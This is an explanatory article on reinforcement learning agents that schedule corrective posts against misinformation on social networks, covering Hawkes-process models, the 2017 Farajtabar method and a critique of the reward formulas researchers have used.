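# Reinforcement learning for steering what social media users see against misinformation: how it works and what it risks

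## What does it mean to steer exposure to misinformation?

Steering exposure to misinformation means changing which posts social media users see, so that the mix of false and accurate posts comes close to a level someone has chosen. Since 2017, a small body of research has treated this as a control problem, like running a refinery. The main tool is reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) tries actions, gets a numerical score for the results and works towards the behaviour that scores highest.

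*Bellman Meets Hawkes* (Qu, Tan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a very simple case. User B follows user A, who posts a false story that B may believe and share. A moderator who notices has to decide whether to show B an accurate post on the same subject, and if so, when and through whom. Doing nothing may be right if B would have scrolled past the story anyway. Acting at once might reach B before B shares it, but moderators need time to react, and Qu and colleagues allow for a short delay. The accurate post could go straight to B, or it could come from a third account that B follows. It would then also reach that account's other followers, some of whom may have seen A's story too. Common sense would be enough to make these decisions for two users, but not for two hundred thousand.

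The accurate post is a corrective post, meaning one that somebody spreads to counter false ones. A's false post stays up. B's exposure to a given kind of post is the number of times B is shown such posts. Researchers usually estimate it by counting how many such posts the accounts B follows have published.

### Adding posts instead of removing them

Platforms have mostly acted on false posts by deleting them, ranking them lower or labelling them. *Addressing Hoaxes and Fake News* (Mosseri, 2016), by Facebook's head of News Feed, describes the December 2016 scheme that early researchers had in mind. Users reported suspected hoaxes, and Facebook passed the reports to outside fact-checking organisations. A story that failed the check was flagged as "disputed", with a link to an explanation, and might also appear lower in the feed. People could still share it after seeing a warning, but nobody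 could pay to promote it.

In *Fake News Mitigation via Point Process Based Intervention* (2017), Farajtabar, Yang and colleagues argued against acting directly on false posts because it requires a lot of human oversight, which is costly and slow. They also argued that hostile users can report true stories as false, and mentioned in passing that acting on posts may violate civil rights. They proposed leaving false posts alone and spreading real news more effectively, so that people who see false stories also see true ones. They assumed, but did not test, that this would make people less convinced by the false stories.

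These reasons are weaker than they look. An agent that matches corrective posts to false ones has to count the false ones, so a person or a classifier must still label them first, and malicious reports can still corrupt the labels. Mistakes do less harm than they would under deletion, because if the system wrongly labels a true story, its author keeps the post and the audience, and readers get a rebuttal they didn't need. The advantage over a label with a link is less clear, since that also leaves the post up. The civil rights worry also remains when the controller is a platform, because a feed has limited room and promoting one post pushes others down.

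Meta has since abolished its fact-checking programme in the United States and replaced it with Community Notes, in which ordinary users write the corrections. The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first nationwide vote under the new system (Mantzarlis, 2026, *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*). Volunteers are cheap, but a note appears only once people with opposing politics agree on it. Meta counts more than 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 published notes, which Mündges (2026) calculates as 0.036 notes per contributor in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*.

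Notes therefore cover few false posts. On Instagram, they appeared on just 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked, according to Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*. X's notes are older but did little better before the midterms. NewsGuard found that they had missed 93.1% of false election claims, as The Straits Times reported in *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). AI systems now write notes on X too, so drafting a correction no longer needs a person. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) evaluates seven months of their work. Labelling in 2026 still has much the same weakness that the 2017 critics saw. But a system of corrective posts would share part of that weakness, since it can't answer a claim that nobody has identified as false.

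### Posts that set off other posts

To decide when to act, the moderator needs a model of when posts arrive. The model is built from an event stream, which is a list of posts, shares or replies, each with a time and a type. For example, user A posts the false story at 12:00 and user B shares it at 12:20. The intensity of the stream is the expected rate of events at a particular moment, given all earlier events.

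If the intensity never changed, events would arrive like cars on a quiet street, each independent of the last. Social media doesn't behave that way, because people share what others have just shared. Rizoiu, Lee and colleagues, in *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media* (2017), model such streams with a Hawkes process, after Hawkes, who introduced it in 1971. Each event raises the intensity by a jump, and the effect of the jump then fades:

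λ(t) = μ + Σ α·e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the intensity at time t, and μ is the base rate, the part of the intensity that does not depend on earlier events in the stream. The sum runs over all past events, at times tᵢ. α is the size of the jump, and ω sets how fast it decays.

With a base rate of 0.2 posts an hour, a jump of 0.5 and a decay rate of 1, the intensity is 0.2 while the stream is quiet, or one post every five hours on average. A post at noon raises the intensity to 0.7. If no other post follows, the intensity falls to 0.2 + 0.5 × e^(−1), about 0.38, by one o'clock and is nearly back to 0.2 by three o'clock. If a second post arrives at one o'clock, a burst starts to build, because the new jump adds to what remains of the first and raises the intensity to 0.88.

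The long-run average is 0.4 posts an hour, twice the base rate, because each post that arises on its own leads to an average of one extra post. It directly triggers 0.5 further posts on average (the jump divided by the decay rate), those trigger 0.25, those 0.125, and so on, for a total of one. If the jump were as large as the decay rate, each post would directly trigger one more on average and the predicted posting rate would grow without limit, so modellers keep the jump smaller.

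A network has one such stream per user, and a post by one user raises the intensity of their followers' streams. The single jump size becomes a table of how much each user excites each of the others. Exponential decay is used partly for convenience. Rizoiu and colleagues prefer a slower-fading curve for their own retweet data, but with exponential decay, the excitement left over from past events is a single number per stream that summarizes everything about the past that affects the future. In the example, that number is about 0.18 at one o'clock. A program that has to act on the current situation can use these numbers much more easily than a log of every post.

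A moderator can raise the base rate at which some accounts publish corrective posts, by paying them, prompting them or running them, but can't make B share anything. Suppose the stream above consists of corrective posts and the moderator lifts its base rate from 0.2 to 0.3. The long-run average rises from 0.4 to 0.6, twice the increase in the base rate, but the rise is gradual. *Shaping Social Activity by Incentivizing Users* (Farajtabar, Du and colleagues, 2014) derives a formula that gives an expected gain of 0.1 at the start, 0.14 after an hour and 0.16 after two. If the moderator stops after the first hour, the push will have produced 0.2 extra posts on average. About 0.12 of these fall within the hour and 0.08 come later, so counting only the posts made in that hour would miss two fifths of the effect.

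### Why one decision isn't enough

Reinforcement learning describes problems of this sort in terms of states, actions, policies and rewards. The state is the information available to the agent about the current situation. Qu and colleagues suggest, for instance, using the numbers of false and accurate posts that users have received. The action is the intervention, such as exposing users to a certain type of accurate post. The policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, and training aims to improve it. The reward is the number to be maximized. In this field, it is often a measure of how close the exposure or the intensity comes to a target level, perhaps minus a penalty for acting.

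Because effects arrive late, the agent has to add up rewards over time, and it usually counts later ones for less. With a discount factor of 0.7 (the value in the 2017 simulations), a reward of 1 counts as 0.7 if it comes one stage later and as 0.49 if it comes two stages later, a stage being a fixed period during which one intervention stays in force. The value function gives, for each state, the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on if it follows a given policy:

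V(x) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

where x is the state, the R's are the rewards of successive stages and γ is the discount factor.

Suppose a direct message to B yields a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards, while a post through a well-connected third account yields nothing now and 1 in each of the next two stages. With a discount factor of 0.7, the indirect post is worth 0.7 + 0.49 = 1.19, more than the direct message's 1, but with a discount factor of 0.5 it is worth only 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. The designer's choice of discount factor therefore partly determines who gets the corrective post.

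Repeated decisions are needed because people are unpredictable. If delay were the only difficulty, one could work out the best plan for the whole week on Monday and stick to it, which control theorists call open-loop control. *Multistage Campaigning in Social Networks* (Farajtabar, Ye and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a toy network of four users. An advertiser has two stages to spend its budget and wants even the least-reached group of followers to hear about a new phone. In the first stage, most of the money goes to Sophie, because she influences Bob and Bob influences Jacob. Sophie and then Bob post, but Jacob happens to be travelling and doesn't, so his followers hear nothing. An open-loop plan would not adjust to this, whereas a closed-loop policy bases the second stage on the current state of the network. The other groups are still feeling the effect of the first round,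 so the policy gives Jacob most of the second-stage budget.

This is a reason for closed-loop control, which is older than reinforcement learning. If the Hawkes model is accurate and small enough, dynamic programming can compute a good policy by working backwards from the last stage. With thousands of users, there are too many possible states for this, so a reinforcement learning agent estimates the value function from samples instead. The samples generally come from a simulator that models the users, because trial and error on the public would be slow and could do harm.

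### From selling phones to countering false news

The idea of fighting one campaign with another predates the use of reinforcement learning for this purpose. *Limiting the Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks* (Budak, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2010) cites a soldier's messages from inside Fort Hood during the shooting there, whose mistaken reports of several gunmen spread through Twitter and on to television. In the paper's model, a "bad" campaign starts from one person and somebody detects it after a delay. The defender then picks a limited number of people to start a "good" campaign, so that as few users as possible end up adopting the bad one. Finding the best people to pick is computationally intractable in general, though on Facebook data, rules of thumb that need little computation mostly did about as well as a more careful search. However, the defender chooses only once and each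 user adopts one story permanently, so the model doesn't account for users seeing each story repeatedly.

The ideas of repeated exposure and graded effort came from a different line of research. In the 2014 paper, Farajtabar and colleagues asked how to get people to use an online service at a desired rate, say twice a day each, by giving incentives to a few of them. They separated the events that users start themselves from those that other users provoke, and worked out how much to increase the first kind to reach a target for the total. Their data covered 60,000 Twitter users and over 7.5 million uses of a link-shortening service. The 2016 paper on campaigning added stages and feedback, and controlled exposure instead of activity. Wang, Theodorou and colleagues, in *A Stochastic Differential Equation Framework for Guiding Online User Activities* (2016), used different mathematics to achieve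 closed-loop control and named containing rumours and misinformation as one possible use.

In 2017 Farajtabar and colleagues combined earlier methods to address false news, modeling false posts and corrective posts as two competing sets of Hawkes processes, with a policy that adjusts the corrective posts in response to both. *Cheshire* (2017), by Zarezade, De and colleagues, used closely related tools to maximize activity among a network's users. This history matters for reading later work because the methods were developed to raise usage and sell things, and they still measure how often people post and how often posts reach them.

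### Who does the steering

The moderator can be the platform itself or an outside campaign. In the 2014 paper, it is the platform's host, which can reward users for taking the initiative but does not interfere directly with how they respond to one another. A platform is by far the best placed to steer exposure, because it has records of what it showed to whom and can change the feed itself. An outside campaign, such as a health charity or a group of fact-checkers, has to work through accounts it owns or accounts whose owners it can persuade, and it sees only what is public. The 2017 paper tested its method on Twitter from this outside position, using ordinary accounts.

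The third candidate is a state. In their 2016 paper, Farajtabar and colleagues say that governments, public media and corporations already use social media to steer public opinion, and they present their method as a cost-effective way to do so. Wang and colleagues go further in one example, where they control a user's opinion, measured on a scale with zero as neutral. They write that a network moderator may ask a user to move from −3 to 1 in one day, and the policy calculates how strongly to influence the user.

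## How is a network of posting users turned into a control problem?

The model that Farajtabar and colleagues published in 2017 gives every user two event streams, one for the false posts they share and one for the corrective posts. Each stream is a Hawkes process, so a network of 300 users, the standard size in their simulations, has 600 of them. The intensity of user i's corrective stream is

λᵢ(t) = μᵢ + uᵢ + Σ αᵢⱼ·e^(−ω(t − tⱼ))

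Here μᵢ is the user's own base rate and uᵢ is the amount the agent adds to it. The sum runs over all earlier corrective posts by anyone in the network. A post by user j at time tⱼ raises i's intensity by αᵢⱼ, and the effect fades at rate ω. The false stream has the same form, except that its sum runs over false posts and the agent adds nothing.

The influence strengths αᵢⱼ are the same in both streams. If B tends to share what A posts, B does so equally for a hoax and for its rebuttal. This assumption means that only one set of estimates is needed, but it is doubtful. The survey *Combating Fake News* (2019) favours separate parameters, since people may not influence each other equally strongly with true and false news.

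The self-excitation is better supported. *Conspiracy Theory Rabbit Holes Emerge via Interacting Contagions* (2026) compares models of how often people share the same conspiracy theory again. A Hawkes process fits these repeated shares much better than a Poisson process, in which earlier shares have no effect on later ones. But this result concerns repeated shares by the same person. The model uses a different mechanism for how people first take up a theory, so the result doesn't confirm the influence between users that a corrective campaign relies on.

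### What counts as exposure

Farajtabar and colleagues calculate exposure using a follower matrix, a table with a 1 wherever the user in the row follows the user in the column and a 0 elsewhere. Everyone also counts as their own follower. Multiplying this matrix by the list of post counts gives each user's exposure.

Suppose B follows A and C, who follow nobody. A publishes three false posts, B shares one of them, and C publishes two corrective posts.

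| User | False posts made | Corrective posts made | Exposure to false posts | Exposure to corrective posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

B's four exposures include B's own share. The total counts posts rather than people, so one user who gets the same story four times adds as much as four users who get it once. It also includes posts that B never looked at. Farajtabar and colleagues acknowledge that a follower who stays off Twitter for a day misses that day's posts, and suggest estimating when users are online.

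### What the agent can change

At the start of each stage, the agent chooses a value of u for each account at its disposal and keeps it fixed until the stage ends. Its choices have to satisfy

Σ cᵢuᵢ ≤ budget, and 0 ≤ uᵢ ≤ capᵢ

where cᵢ is the price of raising account i's base rate by one unit. The cap reflects how much one account can reasonably post. Since u can't be negative, the agent can buy more corrective posts but can't pay anyone to post less.

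The agent sets the rate of extra posts, not their exact times. If the account belongs to a volunteer, nobody knows when the extra posts will come. If the campaign owns the account, a program posts at random times drawn according to that rate. Shorter stages give finer control over timing.

The budget is supposed to make the problem hard, but in most stages of the simulation, the caps on individual accounts must have limited spending instead. Each of the twenty accounts that can spread corrective posts has a price of 1 and a cap of at most 0.5, so together they can use at most 10 units. The budget for each stage is a random number between 0 and 150.

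### How far a push travels

In the earlier one-user example, adding 0.1 to the base rate raised the long-run rate by 0.2, a multiplier of 2. In general, the long-run rate r is the base rate μ plus the rate of posts triggered by earlier posts. If each post directly triggers n others on average, a number called the branching ratio, then r = μ + nr.

The multiplier is therefore 1/(1 − n). *Field master equation theory of the self-excited Hawkes process* (2020) explains that n is also the share of all events that earlier events triggered, so a moderator can guess the multiplier from data. If half of all corrective posts are reactions to earlier ones, each paid post leads to two in total, including itself. If only a tenth are, it leads to 1.11, and the campaign has to pay for about 90% of the posts it gets.

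For a whole network, Farajtabar and colleagues gave the corresponding formula in 2014:

r = (I − J/ω)⁻¹μ

Here r and μ are lists with one entry per user, J is the table of the jumps αᵢⱼ, and I is the identity matrix. The formula holds only if the branching dies out, which requires the largest eigenvalue of J/ω to be below 1.

Different accounts can have very different multipliers. Suppose that B is C's only follower and eventually shares half of what C posts, and that B has 100 followers who never share corrective posts. An extra post by B produces 101 exposures, counting B. An extra post by C produces two exposures directly (C and B) and, on average, another 50.5 through B's sharing, for a total of 52.5. If a post by C costs one unit of money and a post by B costs three, each unit buys 52.5 exposures through C and 33.7 through B, so C is the better buy.

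However, C's advantage takes time to appear. With a decay rate of 1 and stages of an hour, only 0.18 of the expected half share arrives in the hour when the agent pays for C's post. In that hour, C yields 20.6 exposures per unit of money against B's 33.7, so an agent that considered only that hour would pay B. If the agent counts later hours with a discount factor of 0.7, C's figure rises to 39.6. To choose correctly, the agent needs to estimate what happens after the current stage, which requires a description of the current situation.

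### What the agent has to remember

With exponential decay, one number per stream can summarize the past because the effect of each post splits into two factors. For a post at time s, the start of a stage at τ and any later time t,

e^(−ω(t − s)) = e^(−ω(t − τ)) · e^(−ω(τ − s))

The first factor on the right is the same for every past post. The program can therefore multiply each post's second factor by its jump and add up the results once to get a total, y. From then on, the effect of the whole past is y·e^(−ω(t − τ)), whether y came from one recent post or many old ones.

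Other decay curves don't allow this. Suppose the effect of a post after t hours were 0.5/(1 + t)². One post from an hour ago would have an effect of 0.125, and so would four posts from three hours ago combined. An hour later, the single post's effect would be 0.056 and the four older posts' combined effect would be 0.08. Because equal totals can diverge later, the agent would have to keep the full list of posting times.

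The state in the 2017 model contains the leftover value y for each user in each stream, and the number of false and corrective posts each user made in recent stages, normally the last two. For 300 users, this makes 600 leftover values and 1,200 counts.

The counts aren't needed to predict posts, since y already contains everything about the past that affects future posts. Farajtabar and colleagues include the counts because they use only counts to estimate the value of a state. This loses some information, because posts from the first and last minutes of an hour add equally to the count, although at a decay rate of 1 the older post has lost almost two thirds of its effect by the end of the hour.

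### Learning what a situation is worth

Farajtabar and colleagues approximate the value function with a weighted sum of the 1,200 counts plus a constant, so training has to find 1,201 numbers.

The Bellman equation determines the weights. It sets the value of a state equal to the expected reward in the current stage plus the discounted value of the next state. Suppose there were only one count, and each post in it brought a reward of 1 in the current stage and was followed by half a post on average in the next. With a discount factor of 0.7, the weight w would satisfy w = 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 × w, so each post would be worth about 1.54.

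With many users, a weighted sum usually can't satisfy the equation in every state. Farajtabar and colleagues use least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD), which finds an approximate solution. A temporal difference is the gap between the two sides of the equation for one sampled state. LSTD chooses the weights so that, for each count, the gaps multiplied by that count average to zero. This gives a system of linear equations, which a computer solves directly instead of adjusting the weights little by little.

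The full training procedure is:

1. Draw a set of sample states from the simulator (1,000 in the main simulations) and start with some policy.
2. For each state, calculate the expected reward and the expected counts in the next state under that policy, then solve for the weights.
3. For each state, find the intervention with the highest sum of expected reward and discounted value of the next state. These interventions form the new policy.
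4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the weights almost stop changing.

A thousand samples can't determine 1,201 weights uniquely, so an implementation at this size needs an extra rule, such as a preference for small weights. In a separate check, the error in the estimated value stopped shrinking after about 4,000 samples, and Farajtabar and colleagues suspect that the true value function isn't a weighted sum of counts. This is clearly the case for one of their two rewards, which multiplies each user's exposure to false posts by the same user's exposure to corrective posts, because a weighted sum of separate counts can't reproduce a product.

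### Choosing the next intervention

After training, the agent repeats step 3 at the start of every stage, using the actual state. This is a one-step look-ahead, because the agent calculates only the coming stage from the Hawkes model and uses the value function to estimate everything later.

For a single user with a jump of 0.5 and a decay rate of 1, the expected number of corrective posts in the next hour is

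1.21 × (base rate + u) + 0.79 × y

If the base rate is 0.2 and a post from an hour ago has left a y of 0.18, the user will make 0.39 posts on average without an intervention and 0.51 with a push of 0.1. For a network, matrices replace the two coefficients. The printed versions contain two errors, so it is safer to derive them again when rebuilding the agent. The formula for false posts uses the leftover from corrective posts, and another formula divides by the decay rate instead of multiplying by it. The second error has no effect at a decay rate of 1, used in the simulations, but would have a large effect at 0.1, used in the Twitter test.

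These formulas greatly reduce the amount of data an agent needs. An agent without a model of its surroundings has to learn what each action is worth in each state, usually as a Q-function. For that it needs examples of many interventions in many situations, and u can take infinitely many values for each account. An agent with a Hawkes model only has to learn what states are worth, because it can calculate where an intervention leads without having tried it.

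When the reward multiplies the two exposures, the expected result is a sum with one term per account, so the agent can give each account a score per unit of money. It raises the highest-scoring account to its cap, then the next highest, and so on until the budget runs out or no account with a positive score is left. One part of the score reflects how many exposures the account would bring in this stage to people who are getting false posts. The other part reflects later stages and stays fixed after training because the value function is a weighted sum. Neither part depends on how many corrective posts people have already received.

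### Why averages aren't enough

The other reward penalizes the squared gap between a user's exposures to false and corrective posts. Two streams with the same average can differ widely on any given day, so the expected squared gap is the square of the difference between the averages plus the variance of each stream. To calculate it, the agent needs second moments, which are averages of squares and products of the counts, as well as the averages of the counts themselves.

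Variation in post counts can change how much an agent should intervene. Suppose an account's false stream has a base rate of 0.3 and its corrective stream 0.2, both have a jump of 0.5 and a decay rate of 1, and both start the day silent. Over 24 hours, the account will make 13.8 false posts and 9.2 corrective ones on average. To make these averages equal, an agent would add 0.1 to the corrective base rate. But posts in a Hawkes stream come in bursts, so the variance of the corrective count is 34, compared with 9.2 if posts arrived independently, and adding 0.1 to the base rate raises that variance by 17. The increase that minimizes the expected squared gap between the two counts is therefore only about 0.06.

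However, including second moments here changes the agent's push much more than it improves the reward. The expected squared gap is 99 with the smaller push and 102 with the larger one. The difference is small because most of the squared gap comes from chance, which no push can remove.

Farajtabar and colleagues' 2016 method used only averages. It planned all the remaining stages as if users would behave exactly as expected, carried out the first step and then planned again. Formulas for second moments existed, but only for streams that had settled into their long-run behaviour. A campaign keeps changing the base rates, so its streams may never settle. The 2017 paper therefore derives second moments for streams that are still changing. *Markovian multivariate Hawkes population processes* (2025) gives a method that also covers higher moments. These are tedious to write out by hand, but standard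 numerical software can compute them.

### What the agent takes as given

*Cluster-Based Social Reinforcement Learning* (Goindani and Neville, 2020) extends the 2017 model and states explicitly that every post comes with a label. The agent has no way to represent uncertainty about a label, so if a classifier gives a post a 60% probability of being false, someone has to label it true or false before it enters a stream.

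The agent also needs the follower links and the influence strengths. For the Twitter test, Farajtabar and colleagues had to estimate the strengths from two months of activity in a network of 1,894 users and 23,407 links. Xu, Deng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifying Cost-effective Debunkers for Multi-stage Fake News Mitigation Campaigns*, treat this as a drawback. They keep the leftover values and recent counts in the state but replace the Hawkes formulas with a neural network that learns to predict the next state. They say the only other information the agent needs is how many followers each user has. That is true when it picks an intervention, but training still requires the links because the reward uses the full follower matrix. Outside social media, *Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning for Controlled Hawkes Jump-Diffusions* (2026) aims to control self-exciting streams in an unknown environment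 and applies its method to cyberattacks.

The most important assumption is that the streams of corrective and false posts are independent. Each kind of post triggers more of its own kind but does not affect the other. For the reward that multiplies exposures, the average of the product therefore equals the product of the averages, so the agent does not need second moments. Goindani and Neville make the same assumption for the same purpose.

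As a result, no intervention can change the expected number of false posts in the model. The model can't represent C's rebuttal convincing B not to share the hoax, and the agent can earn reward only by changing how many corrective posts people get. Farajtabar and colleagues acknowledge that mitigation, as they define it, doesn't necessarily reduce false posts, and they propose adding interactions between the streams in future work. The independence assumption also leaves out a possible harm. A rebuttal might draw attention to a story that few people had noticed, and an agent trained in this simulator couldn't learn to avoid that.

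Such interactions are easy to add only if they make posts more frequent. If rebuttals led to more false posts, a larger table of positive jumps could represent the effect, and the formulas for averages would still work. For rebuttals to suppress false posts, the jumps would have to be negative. Enough negative jumps would push the intensity below zero, but a rate can't be negative. If a rule stopped the intensity at zero, the linear formulas that the look-ahead depends on would no longer hold.

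Models from epidemiology avoid this difficulty by tracking what people believe. In *The SIS Competition Model for Conflicting Rumors* (2026), everyone supports one of two opposing opinions and may or may not be spreading it. Hearing the opposing rumour can convert people, who then start to spread their new opinion. A correction can therefore take spreaders away from the false story, as most people would expect. But the equations describe fractions of a population, so a moderator can't use them to choose which account should post in the next hour.

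## What does the reward ask the agent to do?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent only to maximize its reward, so whoever writes the reward formula decides what countering misinformation means in practice. In 2017 Farajtabar and colleagues called mitigating fake news "a vague and qualitative goal" and offered two example formulas to make it precise. Other researchers have since based rewards on the rate of false posts, the number of people who believe them, or the emotional tone of what people read. These formulas would make an agent behave quite differently, and most also reward some outcomes that nobody would want.

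### Matching corrective posts to false ones

Both of the 2017 formulas compare two numbers for each user i in each stage: Mᵢ, the user's exposure to corrective posts, and Fᵢ, the user's exposure to false ones. The correlation reward multiplies them and averages the products over all n users:

R = (1/n) Σ MᵢFᵢ

The thinking is that people who see more false news should also see more true news. The difference reward averages squared gaps instead:

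R = −(1/n) Σ (Mᵢ − Fᵢ)²

Its highest value is 0, which the agent gets when every user sees exactly as many corrective posts as false ones.

Suppose three users see four, one and no false posts, and the agent has five corrective exposures to share out among them.

| Corrective exposures | Correlation reward | Difference reward | Users who saw false posts but no corrective ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 0, 0 | 6.67 | −0.67 | 1 |
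| 4, 1, 0 | 5.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 3.33 | −2 | 0 |
| 1, 4, 0 | 2.67 | −6 | 0 |

The correlation reward is highest when the first user gets all five corrective exposures. Each exposure adds 4/3 to the score if it goes to the first user but only 1/3 if it goes to the second, and the fifth exposure adds as much as the first. The difference reward is highest with an exact match. In a real network, a post goes to all of an account's followers and each account has a cap. Corrective posts would therefore spread more widely than in this example, but the agent would have the same preferences.

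The last column shows another objective from Farajtabar and colleagues' introduction, which is to minimize the number of users who see false news and no real news. Neither of their formulas does this. If the agent had only three corrective exposures, it would maximize either reward by giving all three to the first user and none to the second.

Goindani and Neville want users to receive at least as much true news as false. Giving the three users four, one and no corrective posts meets this goal. Yet the correlation reward they use is higher when all five posts go to the first user, which does not meet it. They also explain the reward the wrong way round, writing that people who see more true news must see more false news. This is presumably a slip, but it doesn't affect the formula, because swapping M and F leaves the product unchanged. Their version also scores original posts and reposts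 separately and adds the results, so a user who sees a false repost and a corrective original post contributes nothing to the reward.

The name "correlation" is misleading, since a statistical correlation would measure whether the two exposures vary together. If all three users got ten corrective posts each, the exposures would not vary together, but the reward would be 16.67. The reward rises with the number of posts of either kind. If the false exposures doubled to eight, two and none, the reward for giving all five corrective posts to the first user would also double, from 6.67 to 13.33. A network with no false posts would get a reward of 0, the lowest possible value. A platform therefore can't use the reward to measure harm or to compare one month with the next.

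The reward can still rank policies in a simulation where all of them face the same false posts. Farajtabar and colleagues measured each method's total reward as a ratio to that of a random policy, and theirs collected roughly 20% more. Their method therefore sent corrective posts where the formula gave more reward, but this is little evidence of whether users were better informed.

The ranking depends on the assumption that corrective posts don't affect false ones. Without it, the correlation reward would become dangerous, because the agent would gain by provoking false posts and lose by preventing them. If a user sees four false posts and four corrective ones, the product is 16. If the corrective posts drew attention to the hoax and the user saw a fifth false post, the product would rise to 20. If they persuaded people to stop sharing the hoax and the user saw only two false posts, the product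 would fall to 8.

The difference reward doesn't have this fault, but it penalizes too many corrective posts as much as too few. Two rebuttals shown to someone who saw no false posts lower the reward as much as two unanswered false posts. This is partly reasonable because people have limited attention. But the reward also gives the same perfect score to a network with no false posts and to one where everybody sees fifty false posts and fifty rebuttals, which is harder to defend. The formula also assumes that one corrective post makes up for one false post, which is a guess about psychology.

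Both rewards count exposures within a single stage, so they can penalize late corrections or give them no credit. Suppose a user sees four false posts in the evening and four corrective posts the next morning, with a new stage starting in between. Before averaging, the difference reward subtracts 16 for the evening and a discounted 16 for the morning. Without the corrective posts it would subtract only the first 16, so a late correction scores worse than none. The correlation reward is 0 with or without the corrective posts. Longer stages would make this problem less common, and keeping a running total of unanswered false posts would avoid it.

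A formula closer to Goindani and Neville's goal is possible. For ordinary campaigns, Farajtabar and colleagues had suggested in 2016 that exposures should stop counting once they exceed what a user will tolerate:

R = (1/n) Σ min(Eᵢ, βᵢ)

where Eᵢ is the user's expected exposure to the campaign and βᵢ is the cap. If one counts corrective exposures and caps them at the number of false posts the user has seen, the exact match scores 1.67 and giving everything to the first user scores 1.33. Extra rebuttals then earn nothing but also cost nothing. The drawback is mathematical. Averages and second moments are no longer enough, because the expected value of a minimum of two random counts depends on their whole distribution. The agent would usually have to estimate it by running many simulations.

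### Aiming at a target level

Qu and colleagues score how fast posts arrive, regardless of who sees them. At each time step, their reward is

R = −Σ (λₖ* − λₖ)² − 0.1c

where λₖ is the current intensity of false posts of type k and λₖ* is its target level. The action cost c is 1 if the agent inserts a corrective post and 0 if it does nothing. In words, the agent loses the squared distance from the targets, plus a small charge for each intervention. The next section deals with the algorithm that maximizes this reward.

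The smaller of the two simulations has four types of false news, each with a target of 0.3, and four types of corrective post, which have no targets. If false news disappeared completely, each type would be 0.3 below its target, and the reward would be −4 × 0.3² = −0.36. The reward would be the same if one type reached 0.9, three times its target, while the others stayed on target, because −0.6² is also −0.36. In the larger simulation, the eight types of false news have targets of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, with each value used twice. Removing all false news there gives a reward of −0.60, which is worse than the −0.49 given when one type with a target of 0.1 reaches 0.8 and the others stay on target.

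This happens because squaring removes the sign, so undershooting is penalized as much as overshooting. When false news is below its target, the agent gains by bringing it back up, if it can. Qu and colleagues write that true and false news generally inhibit each other, but the standard Hawkes process they describe has only positive jumps. If their simulator worked that way, corrective posts could never reduce false ones, and the agent could improve its reward only by increasing types of news that had fallen below target.

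None of this matters much if the simulation is only a test of control, since any target will show whether an algorithm can hit it. It would matter to a platform that copied the formula. The simplest remedy is to set the targets to zero, because an intensity can't be negative and so can't undershoot zero. Another is to penalize only intensities above the target:

R = −Σ max(0, λₖ − λₖ*)² − 0.1c

With this one-sided penalty and targets of 0.3, the absence of false news scores 0, and one type at 0.9 still scores −0.36. But the agent gains nothing by reducing a type from 0.3 to 0.1, so the platform in effect tolerates false news up to the target. With a target of zero, the agent keeps trying to reduce false news until the expected gain is smaller than the penalty for acting.

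The action cost also leads the agent to leave some deviations uncorrected. Suppose a corrective post would bring one type back to its target for a single time step. If the type is off by x, the gain is x² and the action cost is 0.1, so posting is worthwhile only if x is greater than about 0.32. A type at 0.6, twice its target of 0.3, loses only 0.09 per step, so the agent leaves it alone. If the effect lasted ten steps, a deviation of just over 0.1 would be enough, ignoring discounting. A post that corrects several types at once can also be worthwhile at smaller deviations. Some penalty for acting is sensible, since otherwise the agent would fill people's feeds with rebuttals for tiny improvements. But the size of the penalty determines how much false news the designer accepts to avoid a corrective post, and doubling it would mean accepting more false news for fewer interventions.

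### Choosing the target levels

The target must be a rate the agent can reach. Suppose the agent controls a stream of corrective posts with a base rate of 0.2 posts an hour, and each post directly triggers half a post on average. Without intervention, the stream settles at 0.4 posts an hour. If the agent can add at most 0.5 to the base rate, the long-run average can't exceed 1.4. Since the agent can only add posts, its long-run target must be between 0.4 and 1.4.

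An unreachable target for one stream can harm results on others, because a squared penalty gives the most reward for narrowing the largest gap. If one stream is 1.0 short of its target and another is 0.2 short, raising the first by 0.1 improves the reward by 0.19, while raising the second by the same amount improves it by 0.03. An agent with a limited budget would keep focusing on the first stream, even if that stream could never reach its target.

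Even a well-chosen target doesn't bring the penalty down to zero, because the intensity jumps with every post. If the stream above has a jump of 0.5 and a decay rate of 1, its intensity has a long-run variance of 0.1. With a target of 0.4, the intensity would match the target on average, but the penalty would still average 0.1 per time step. The agent could reduce this penalty somewhat by pushing harder in quiet periods, but it can't prevent the jumps. A score of −0.1 may therefore be good, and the only way to judge it is to compare it with the scores of other policies on the same stream.

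The targets don't have to be the same for everyone. The 2016 paper by Farajtabar and colleagues includes a least-squares objective:

R = −(1/n) ‖DE − γ‖²

Here E lists the users' expected exposures and γ lists the targets. The matrix D can combine users into groups, so a designer can set a different target for each group. For example, if people in a flooded town faced a false rumour about drinking water, a health authority could set a high target for corrective posts there and a low one elsewhere. A political campaign could use the same mathematics to single out undecided voters.

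With a single target for the whole network, some people may get nothing. If the target is an average of two corrective posts per user, the agent can reach it by showing twenty posts each to a tenth of the users and none to the rest. The 2016 paper also offers an objective that prevents this by maximizing the exposure of the user who has the least. But the agent may then spend most of its budget on a few people who are hard to reach.

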